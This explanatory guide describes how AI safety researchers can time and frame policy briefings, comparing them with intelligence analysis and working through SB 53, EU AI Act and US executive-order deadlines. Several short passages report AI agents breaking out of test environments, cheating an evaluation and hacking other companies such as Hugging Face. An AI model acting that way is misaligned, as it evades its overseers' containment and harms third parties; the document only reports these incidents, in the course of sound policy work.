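# How AI safety researchers can brief policymakers under fixed regulatory deadlines

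## What a briefing is, and why intelligence analysis is the comparison

A briefing is a short written or spoken account of what is known about a question, for someone who has to make a decision. Civil servants brief ministers, and intelligence officers brief presidents. AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, now brief governments too, because governments have begun to regulate AI. Their audience is legislators and their staff, civil servants, regulators, and the standards bodies that act for them. These officials often work to a deadline set by law, and the relevant research may be unfinished or in dispute when they need an answer.

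### A threshold in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, places duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Legislators expected this threshold to become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to change the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including input from academics, how easily a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Legislature has to adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, although earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney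 general rewrite the definitions directly.

In this case the implementation date is 1 January 2027, the day a legal duty starts to apply or by which an authority must have acted. Outsiders had to submit their input seven months earlier, because the department reviews only what reached its online form before 1 June 2026.

Suppose a researcher doubts that 10²⁶ training operations is the right threshold for defining frontier models. Her best evidence is GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists this estimate alongside the totals that other developers published for their own models. The estimate is about two thirds of the threshold, and a definition of the frontier that excludes GPT-5 looks wrong.

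There is also a reasonable case against her view. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more training compute in each generation, and expects growth to resume. It also concedes that "training compute" is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes the practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller one's total. Other models do cross the threshold. The first in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and if current trends continue, around 30 models will have crossed it by the start of 2027. So the threshold may be sound and GPT-5 an exception. *Beyond Training* (2026), which appeared in September, too late for the form, raises a different objection. It argues that training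 thresholds are a useful first screen but are not enough on their own, because they ignore the computing power a model uses each time someone runs it.

Other deadlines are even shorter. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state bodies to recommend new AI safety rules by 16 November (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies. Anyone studying those incidents had 59 days to finish or had to brief policymakers on incomplete work.

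To brief the department honestly, the researcher has to distinguish findings, judgments and assumptions. A finding is what a test, an experiment or an incident report showed under stated conditions, for example that a model solved 40 of 100 tasks with a given set of tools. A judgment is a conclusion that someone draws from findings, and it may be wrong even if all the findings are right. It usually also depends on assumptions, which are things the writer treats as true without having shown them. The GPT-5 figure is a judgment, because Epoch AI estimated it from outside the company. A researcher who writes "GPT-5 falls below the threshold" also assumes that the estimate counts everything the statute counts. The statute includes reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a developer applies after the original run. If the estimate left much of that out, the true total could be closer to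 the threshold or even above it.

Analysis describes the facts, what may happen and what each option would probably do. Advocacy is trying to persuade an official to choose a particular option. For example, "A lower threshold would cover GPT-5, along with a number of less capable models" is analysis, while "The department should lower the threshold" is advocacy. Researchers can legitimately send a government either, but an official who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how much of the document is evidence.

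### Intelligence analysis and its rules

Governments have long employed people to brief decision-makers on uncertain and disputed matters. Intelligence analysts, at agencies such as the CIA, use secret reports, intercepted messages, satellite pictures and public material to assess what foreign powers are able and likely to do. They write for presidents, cabinet members, diplomats, military commanders and legislators. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology drawn mostly from the agency's journal, describes these readers as busy, especially when new to the job. Many serve limited terms and arrive with little or no background in intelligence. They want regular contact with analysts who know their needs and deadlines, and general, routine papers serve them least well. Most of this comes from interviews and the recollections of analysts and policymakers,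 so it is good evidence of what readers ask for but weaker evidence of what helps them decide.

Outsiders demanded better intelligence analysis after the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and again after India's nuclear tests in 1998. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction then led to two major commissions and a change in the law. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made a named person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. *Objectivity*, an archived page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, quotes the law's requirements that analysis be timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all sources, and produced with proper "tradecraft", meaning analysts' working methods.

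ODNI turned that list into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The first version bears the date 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the then director James Clapper signed on 2 January 2015, replaced it. Two technical amendments have followed. One gave independent standing to the analytic ombuds, an official to whom analysts can take complaints of bias or political pressure. The other obliges agency heads to train their analysts in the standards every year. ODNI approved the standards again in June 2023. There are five:

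- Analysts must be objective, which means being aware of their own assumptions and taking account of other views and contrary information.
- They must be independent of political consideration, and so may not shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy.
- They must be timely, delivering analysis while the reader can still act on it and keeping track of the reader's schedule in order to do so.
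- They must draw on all available sources, and identify the important gaps in what they have.
- They must follow nine tradecraft standards, which govern how a paper handles matters such as sources, uncertainty and alternative explanations.

These rules came out of failures, so ICD 203 is best read as a list of what investigators and legislators thought had gone wrong. It is harder to establish whether the rules fixed those problems. ODNI evaluates hundreds of papers and interviews senior readers, but a review that measures papers against the standards can only show whether analysts comply with them. Compliance can also become a formality. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, calls the adoption of the standards a high point but warns that tradecraft may become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

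### How far the comparison goes

Much of what a government would want to know about an AI model is held inside the company that built it, so a researcher estimating GPT-5's training run is in a position somewhat like that of an intelligence analyst estimating a foreign reactor's output. Like analysts, researchers brief busy readers, since a state technology department has plenty to do besides AI. The stakes are also high whichever way an official errs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench bad policy, and rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Analysts also face pressure to be quick, and Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital systems that reward speed can make it harder for them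 to hold back when the evidence is thin.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who pays the writer. An analyst is a government employee with a formal duty of objectivity and an ombuds to turn to. Those protections can fail, and Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching US analysts to keep quiet. But most researchers don't have them at all. They depend on grants, universities, think tanks or AI companies, and they move between these. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, by the time it was published one contributor had gone to Anthropic, two to the funder Coefficient Giving and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of the advisory group had joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that anyone slanted their writing, but they give an official reason to ask about interests, and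 most researchers have no formal duty of objectivity to cite in reply.

A researcher's published evidence is easier to check than an intelligence analyst's classified sources. A policymaker who reads a classified assessment often has to trust the analyst's description of the sources, whereas the policymaker's own staff and hostile experts can examine a published study. However, the researcher can use only what she is free to reveal. California's form, for example, asks people not to send anything confidential, and the department may publish every response under the sender's name.

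Analysts also brief the same offices week after week and adjust to feedback on what was useful, while the researcher in the California case had one form and one closing date. Intelligence agencies do use outsiders. Under a directive that FAS described, they were to build ties with academics and think tanks because they would seldom have all the expertise their customers demanded. But the outsiders inform an analyst who knows the reader and writes the briefing, whereas AI researchers often have to provide the expertise and write the briefing themselves.

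US intelligence agencies make no policy recommendations, and their analysts accept that limit as part of the work. AI researchers have no such general rule, and governments often want their advice. When Newsom's 59 days were up, his office announced the outcome in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State officials, advised by a panel that included the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, recommended mandatory safety standards, a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. An earlier expert document for the state, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), had kept to general principles. Nelson was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no specific recommendations. Intelligence services separate analysis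 from advocacy by assigning them to different people, but in AI policy the same person may do both in one year, so each document has to keep the two visibly separate.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main existing attempt to inform governments about the risks of AI. Its mandate comes from the AI Safety Summit that world leaders held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, in a team of more than 30. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, as do senior scientists, civil society groups and companies including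 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Montreal institute Mila supply the secretariat. Governments support and comment on the work, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

The Report aims to help with the evidence dilemma by synthesising existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and by identifying where gaps remain. The 2026 edition narrows the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts. These features make the Report more like an intelligence assessment than most writing on AI policy is.

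The Report is still a poor substitute for a briefing. It runs to about 150 pages before the references, serves every government at once, and comes out on its own schedule. The incidents behind Newsom's September order came to light after the February edition. Even when the Report covers the right subject, much work remains, as it did with the California threshold. Months before the department's form closed, Bengio and colleagues had written that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, some of which let a model use more computing power while it answers. That bears directly on a definition that counts only training, but somebody still had to work out what it implied for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, say how sure they were, and send it to one department by the end of May.

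Few experiments have directly tested how officials read and use briefings about AI. Most advice on writing these briefings comes from intelligence practice, or from experiments on other subjects with officials and other readers, so following it means assuming that it carries over. That assumption is fairly safe for some advice. For example, wording that misleads readers about the chance of a coup will probably mislead them about the chance of an AI accident. The assumption is much shakier for advice that depends on the writer and reader having known each other for a long time, which is seldom the case for an outside researcher.

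## Working out what can still be decided before the deadline

California's technology department stopped taking evidence seven months before the date in the statute. In the EU the gap can be more than twice as long. The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, starting on 2 December 2027 for some uses, such as screening job applicants. Which systems count as high-risk depends partly on guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to suggest changes to the draft, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's note *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). A researcher who timed her study of high-risk classification to the date in the Act would finish more than a year too late to comment on the draft.

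In this example, the implementation date is 2 December 2027. The cut-off date, the last day on which new evidence can still change a decision, is 23 July 2026. Researchers can find the implementation date in the law. The cut-off date may be in a consultation notice, but if it isn't published anywhere, they have to work it out.

### Reading the AI Act's calendar

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those stages in July 2026. The main dates are now these:

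| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices start |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act starts to apply, apart from the exceptions listed here; the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban starts on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
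| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines are due on how the Act fits with product-safety law |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance is due on monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |
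| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply |

Most of these dates mark the start of a duty. By then the rule is fixed, and new evidence can only affect how officials enforce it or whether they amend it later. The two guidance deadlines are more useful to a researcher, because Commission staff need evidence while they draft the guidance. Those deadlines are also less reliable, because the Commission has missed its own deadlines under the Act without penalty, whereas a company that misses a duty risks a fine.

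Consultation closing dates are in Commission notices, not in the Act, and the Commission can change them without new legislation. US executive orders often give a number of days instead of a date, so the reader has to count forward from the day of signature. Some obligations have no date. The Omnibus, for example, requires the Commission to request further standards from Europe's standards organisations "without undue delay", and the only way to learn when that will happen is to ask.

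It also helps to know what officials can do to a text at each stage. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt "delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation, to remove duplicate duties for AI in products that other EU law already regulates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. They can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Evidence that would improve the wording therefore has to reach the Commission before it adopts the act, because after that it can only help someone argue for blocking the whole act.

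### How the high-risk dates moved

The high-risk duties are broad. They require, for instance, that a system be accurate and robust, but leave the detail to technical standards. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities start by assuming that it complies, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Without standards, each company has to decide for itself what the law requires.

The Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed.

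The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish the guidelines on which systems are high-risk. On 26 January, a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, signalled that they might be late, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more time to work in comments from companies and others, and that several member states had yet to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. A draft appeared on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026).

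In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did so because it judged that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities together jeopardized the high-risk rules and would raise compliance costs by more than keeping the original dates could justify.

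Accounts of the Omnibus give different adoption dates, mostly because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament (2026) passed a first set of amendments on 26 March and adopted its final position on 16 June, after agreeing the text with the Council. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's official record of legislation, on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have started. When dates conflict, a briefing should use the Official Journal's, because other dates may refer to a vote, a signature or a press release, and only the Official Journal is authoritative on when the law took effect.

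The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed only part of the EU's AI Act, though news reports tended to say that the EU had "delayed the AI Act". It rewrote points (a) and (c) of Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, and added a point (d). It did not change point (b), which covers general-purpose models. Developers of these models, such as OpenAI and Google, have had duties since 2 August 2025. Point (b) held back only the power to fine them, which started on 2 August 2026 as planned. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows additions to the Act in green and deletions in red, which makes this easy to check.

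### Counting back from 2 December 2027

Suppose a researcher has tested software that screens job applications and found that its errors change over the first months of use. She thinks companies should have to check for this after selling a system. The Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a post-market monitoring plan, which sets out how the company will collect data on the system once people are using it. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. She can still influence whether the template covers errors that change over time.

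She starts from 2 December 2027, when providers of recruitment software must have their technical documentation ready, including the monitoring plan. By law, the guidance is due three months earlier. To count back from there to a cut-off date, she also needs to know how long the consultation lasts and how long the Commission takes to finish a text after a consultation closes.

The closest precedent for both is the work on the high-risk classification guidelines. The Commission closed its consultation on the draft on 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). That allows 161 days to finalise the text. The consultation was due to last five weeks, from 19 May to 23 June, but the Commission extended it by a month, to 65 days. An earlier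 consultation, before there was a draft, ran for six weeks, from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

| Step, counting backwards | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start for recruitment software | | 2 December 2027 |
| Guidance on monitoring plans is due | 3 months, set by law | 2 September 2027 |
| Consultation on the draft closes | 161 days | 25 March 2027 |
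| Consultation opens | 35 to 65 days | 19 January to 18 February 2027 |

So the last week her finding could change the guidance is the week of 22 March 2027, just before Easter and more than eight months before the duties start. By then she could probably only get a line or a question added. If she thinks the template needs a different structure, she should tell the people drafting it before the consultation opens, which could be as early as 19 January.

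The calculation depends on some assumptions, and she should write them down next to the dates:

- The Commission will hold a public consultation. The Act requires it to take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not require it to ask the public about this guidance. If it doesn't, the real cut-off is whenever the Board settles its opinion, and she will have to ask the Commission's AI Office when that is.
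- The Commission will need about 161 days. That figure comes from a plan, and the Commission's record is worse than its plans. It took ten months to get from the end of the 2025 consultation to a published draft. At that pace a consultation on the monitoring guidance would have had to close by 1 November 2026. But the 2025 consultation came before anyone had a draft to comment on, and the Omnibus was under negotiation for much of the wait, so it is probably a poor guide.
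- Staff will work on the text until the last day. If the Commission instead aims to finish by 30 July, before the summer break, the same count gives a consultation that closes on 19 February.

The 25 March estimate is based on only two consultations, both about the same guidelines, so it is a planning date rather than a forecast. It mainly shows that the work has to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, not the last. A short email to the AI Office asking about the schedule would help more than refining the calculation.

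The same method shows which deadlines have already passed. A researcher who had a new finding in early December 2026 about which systems should count as high-risk had missed the consultation on the classification guidelines by more than four months. The finding may still be worth sending, because the European Commission says on the page for its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them over time. The guidelines are not binding, but Secure Privacy expects the national authorities to start from them, so a changed example could matter a good deal. Since it is too late to influence the first edition, the researcher should present her finding as a reason to update a particular example.

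### State and federal dates in the US

The American laws leave fewer texts for officials to write, so they offer fewer openings of this kind. One is the yearly review of the definition in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. If the department keeps the same timetable, it will close submissions for its next report around 1 June 2027, so a researcher who missed the 2026 form can start preparing now.

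New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and its requirement for annual independent audits follows in 2028. The legislatures have settled what these laws require, so evidence will be more useful to the people who apply them than to legislators. In Illinois that probably means the auditors, who have about a year to decide what a good audit of an AI developer should check.

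The federal case is the hardest to plan for. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, for a set of cybersecurity measures and 60 days, until 1 August, for its rules on frontier models. The count ran from the date of signature, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish the order until 5 June, so anyone who waited for the official text lost three days.

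Within the 60 days, agencies had to build a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to such models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. The order has no public comment stage. An official said on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

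Newsom's order in California allowed almost the same time, 59 days. With so little time and no comment stage, the cut-off date is whenever the drafters stop talking to outsiders, and only people the drafters already know are likely to find out when that is. A researcher with no contacts in those agencies in June 2026 had practically no way to take part in the drafting. She could have sent them a short paper with little effort, but she would not have known whether it arrived in time.

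### What ICD 203 requires on timing

ODNI's timeliness standard in ICD 203 requires analysis to arrive "in time for it to be actionable". A paper delivered on its due date fails that standard if the reader has already decided. A report on recruitment software published in November 2027 would come out just before the high-risk duties start, but too late for policymakers to act on it.

The directive makes "analytic elements", the offices that analysts work in, responsible for tracking readers' schedules. This is sensible because schedules need constant watching, which is hard for a researcher fully occupied by a study for months. A research group can likewise have one person track the dates for every project. A researcher working alone can subscribe to trackers and law firms' newsletters, though these go out of date.

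The other standards still apply when the deadline is short. ODNI tells analysts to apply them in a way that suits the paper's purpose, sources, readers and production timeline. So analysts with two days to write a paper may use fewer sources and consider fewer alternative explanations than they would with two months, but they still have to separate evidence from judgment.

ICD 203 is a rule, so it offers no evidence that delivering analysis on time changes more decisions. Still, a finding clearly cannot change the wording of a text that officials have already adopted. The advice about timing applies to AI too, but most AI researchers lack an analyst's regular contact with readers. They have to piece a schedule together from public documents, which is why the counting is necessary.

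### Arriving after the text is settled

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's proposals for improving Executive Order 14409. Liu points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's standards for evaluating models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

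These proposals are specific, and Liu addresses the objection that an extra assessor would add time and cost, noting that the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. But the paper came out 69 days after the agencies' deadline and more than two months after an official had described the framework as final, which was too late to shape the first version.

An earlier paper might not have done better, since outsiders had no formal way to comment. The proposals may still be useful, because the order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" their tests, and maintaining them should involve revising them. A researcher can improve a late paper by writing it for the next decision, stating in the first paragraph which revision, renewal or annual review the evidence is for, and addressing it to whoever will run that process. If she can't identify a next decision,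 the work may be better as a journal article than as a briefing.

### Planning around a date that moves

A research group that began a two-year study of high-risk systems in 2024, to be ready by 2 August 2026, would have finished on time and found that the duties it had prepared for were sixteen months away. Its work would still have some value, but its results would describe systems from early 2026. Because AI changes quickly, officials could fairly ask by December 2027 whether those results still held.

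The opposite mistake is to assume a delay covers more than it does. A group that heard about the Omnibus and put off all its AI Act work until 2027 would have missed the start of the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which took effect on the original date.

Smaller deadlines, such as the end of a consultation, can move too. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, as does Digital Policy Alert's entry. That was correct when the consultation opened, but the deadline was later extended, and Osborne Clarke, writing on 18 June, gives the new date. Anyone who relied on an early summary and gave up on 24 June would have lost a month in which the Commission was still accepting evidence.

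The larger change came with plenty of warning. The standards were late by April 2025, and Parliament voted for a first set of amendments in March 2026. As William Fry pointed out, the draft guidelines of 19 May already used the new high-risk dates, although the regulation setting them would not be published for another two months. During those two months, the old dates were still law and the new ones were very likely. The honest way to brief an official was to give both sets of dates, say which was in force, and name the step that would change it.

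A plan can allow for this with little extra work. The researcher notes beside each date the legal text it comes from, when she last checked it, and any proposal that would change it. She also decides early what the smallest version worth sending would be, and has it ready by the earliest plausible date. She sends that version if the deadline falls then, and extends and updates it if the deadline is later. Whether to hold back a result until better evidence arrives depends on more than the deadline.

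## Learning what the official needs to know

The researcher who studied recruitment software has until about 25 March 2027 to send her finding to the European Commission. She studied how the software's errors change over the first months of use, but the Commission staff who write the template for monitoring plans have to decide which checks companies must plan for. Her results may well help them, but she has to work out which parts do and build the briefing around those.

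In *What I Learned in 40 Years of Doing Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Petersen, who spent his career as a CIA analyst and manager, writes that the weakest papers often came from writers who had never settled on a reader and a question. He advises analysts to ask, before they write, who their main reader is and which specific question that reader needs help with. For example, "The demonstrations in Tunisia" is only a topic, but "What options does the Tunisian government have for dealing with their cause?" is a question that somebody in Washington might need to answer. He says good questions are narrow, concern a particular event, and usually need more than a yes or no.

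Petersen also observed that CIA analysts did well when a policymaker sent them a question, and fell short when they had to decide for themselves whom to write for and what question to answer. Outside researchers nearly always have to decide both.

### Three research questions, rewritten for officials

| Research question | Official and task | Question for the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| How do the errors of recruitment software change after a company starts using it? | Commission staff, writing the template for monitoring plans | Which checks during the first months of use would catch errors that tests before sale miss, and what would each cost? |
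| How well does training compute predict what a model can do? | California's Department of Technology, recommending whether to change the definition of a frontier model | Which models would each possible definition cover next year, and could a developer tell in advance? |
| Why do AI agents break out of test environments? | The EU's AI Office, deciding what to demand from developers | Which records or access would show whether a developer's test environment can hold an agent that tries to get out? |

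The rewritten question may call for data the study did not collect. The recruitment researcher measured errors but not cost. She can say so, ask a few software companies what a monthly check would cost them, or drop that half of the question. But if she measured errors every month, she can show how long each problem would have gone unnoticed with a check every six months, which the people writing the template probably cannot find out for themselves.

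In California, a researcher can learn most of what the department needs to know from the statute, which lists what the department must consider. A list of the models that each definition would cover is much closer to what the department has to write than a graph of training compute against test scores, which leaves the department to work out the models itself.

The third pair comes from an incident in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, and researchers naturally want to know why. Days later, on 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents,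 run its own evaluations and request access to models, so its staff had to decide what to ask for.

A US senator needs different information about the same incident. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A researcher could help his office judge whether the answers were complete. Hawley's staff would get little from a briefing meant for the AI Office, such as a list of records to demand under EU law, and vice versa.

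None of the three rewritten questions is about what the official should do. Intelligence officers often face that question, and *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide*, by Barry, Davis and colleagues, suggests that policymakers replace "What should I do?", which requires the analyst to make policy, with a question the analyst can study, such as "Under what circumstances would leader Y change his mind?" Similarly, if an official asks "Should we lower the threshold?", a researcher can offer to say which additional models a lower threshold would cover and what their developers would then have to do.

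Answering an official's question exactly as asked can also fail to tell them what they need to know. Barry and colleagues describe an intelligence organisation that projected future threats to support the purchase of a major weapon, but the projection stopped more than a decade before the end of the weapon's expected life. When critics complained, the intelligence officers replied, "That is what we were tasked to do." If the Commission asks a researcher how accurate recruitment software is today, the researcher should point out that the duties start in December 2027 and will apply for years after that.

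### What one official read and what he ignored

Robert Blackwill handled European and Soviet affairs on the staff of the US National Security Council in 1989 and 1990, while the Soviet bloc was collapsing. *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis* reports what he told Davis, its author, in interviews between 1991 and 1993. Blackwill was often at his desk from seven in the morning until ten at night. In two years he read no National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' formal joint assessments, because he lost nothing by skipping them. He spent about 60 seconds a day on the *National Intelligence Daily*, and only to learn what its readers in Congress might leak. In an earlier job at the State Department, he had ignored the CIA's analytic papers. He called them "nonadhesive" because the writers did not know his goals and gave him nothing he could use to reach them.

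Blackwill also complained about memos that explained what a visiting foreign minister wanted from Washington. They reached him a day or two before the visit, after he had spent weeks shaping its agenda. He knew the security issues thoroughly but had no time to follow politics inside Germany, France and Italy, so he wanted help with the minister's domestic politics. CIA analysts followed those politics, and once they knew what he needed, they sent him a daily cable when he travelled, met his deadlines and answered questions in his office.

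An AI researcher can look for what an official doesn't already know. A lawyer at the AI Office knows the AI Act better than a visiting researcher does, so two pages on its structure would waste her time. She is less likely to know how much a model's test results can change when it has better tools.

Blackwill said he knew of no other official with quite the same arrangement. He could draw on a whole office of analysts, which no outside researcher can match. His account is good evidence of what a very busy official will open, but he and Davis had no way to measure whether his decisions improved.

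Barry and colleagues drew on a wider group, with about 20 interviews and three seminars that included more than 60 intelligence officers and policy officials. These people also wanted material written for particular officials and events, and nearly all the policymakers interviewed complained about the volume of what they received. The CIA co-sponsored the project, and the article mostly collects cases in which intelligence officers and policy officials worked well together. No one in the project compared tailored papers with general ones, so the main evidence that tailoring works is that these practitioners agree it does.

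The evidence is mixed on whether officials want forecasts. Barry and colleagues found that policymakers were often uninterested in intelligence agencies' predictions, or hostile to them, and mainly wanted facts. But Kurata and Ylber surveyed US national security officials in March 2023 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, and found that respondents most wanted improvement in predictive intelligence and in analysis tied to policy options. Possibly both groups wanted forecasts they could act on. The survey is also weak evidence, since only 86 of the 299 people invited answered, all of them had dealt with the policy group before, and many had left government. A researcher with a forecast to offer should ask the official whether it would be useful.

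### How much officials know about AI

Blackwill was an expert in the subject of the papers he ignored, but few legislators are experts in AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for basic tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none.

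Some of the gaps had little to do with technology. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed unacceptable risks, because that is what boards are for. More test results would not have changed that person's mind, because the disagreement was about how companies behave.

García Martínez works for ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and she was also asking these parliamentarians to support its campaign. About one in three did. Her percentages are her own impression of people who had agreed to meet her. An older survey with a better sample had a similar result. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out, found that only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. The sample was representative and included more than 100 MPs, according to Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident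 in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

Officials have used AI much more since then, at least in the US. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Daily use does not teach anyone how an evaluation works, so the knowledge gap may be as wide as it was. But officials can now ask a chatbot what a large language model is, so a researcher who spends her only meeting on general background is covering what they could learn without her.

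### Legislators, staffers, regulators and standards committees

A legislator has to decide whether to support a bill, raise a question or leave the subject alone, and then explain that choice to other people. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were reluctant to speak about an argument they could not easily repeat. Legislators therefore need one or two points that stay accurate when retold from memory. Their interests also vary. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 House roundtable at which members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, energy use, how districts could attract AI firms, and whether the AI race might end in human destruction. A researcher who studies one of these subjects should find the member who asked about it.

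Committees may also think about AI risks differently from researchers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state-level AI committees, found that the committees emphasised isolated risks, while academics stressed how AI risks arise from technology and society together. Such a committee will probably understand a finding about how several risks interact more easily if the briefing starts with a risk the committee has already named.

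Petersen's *The Challenge for the Political Analyst* (2003) warns that policymakers may accept the physics behind a report on missiles but will always argue about politics, where they have good reason to trust their own judgment. So a researcher gains little by telling a senator which AI bill could pass.

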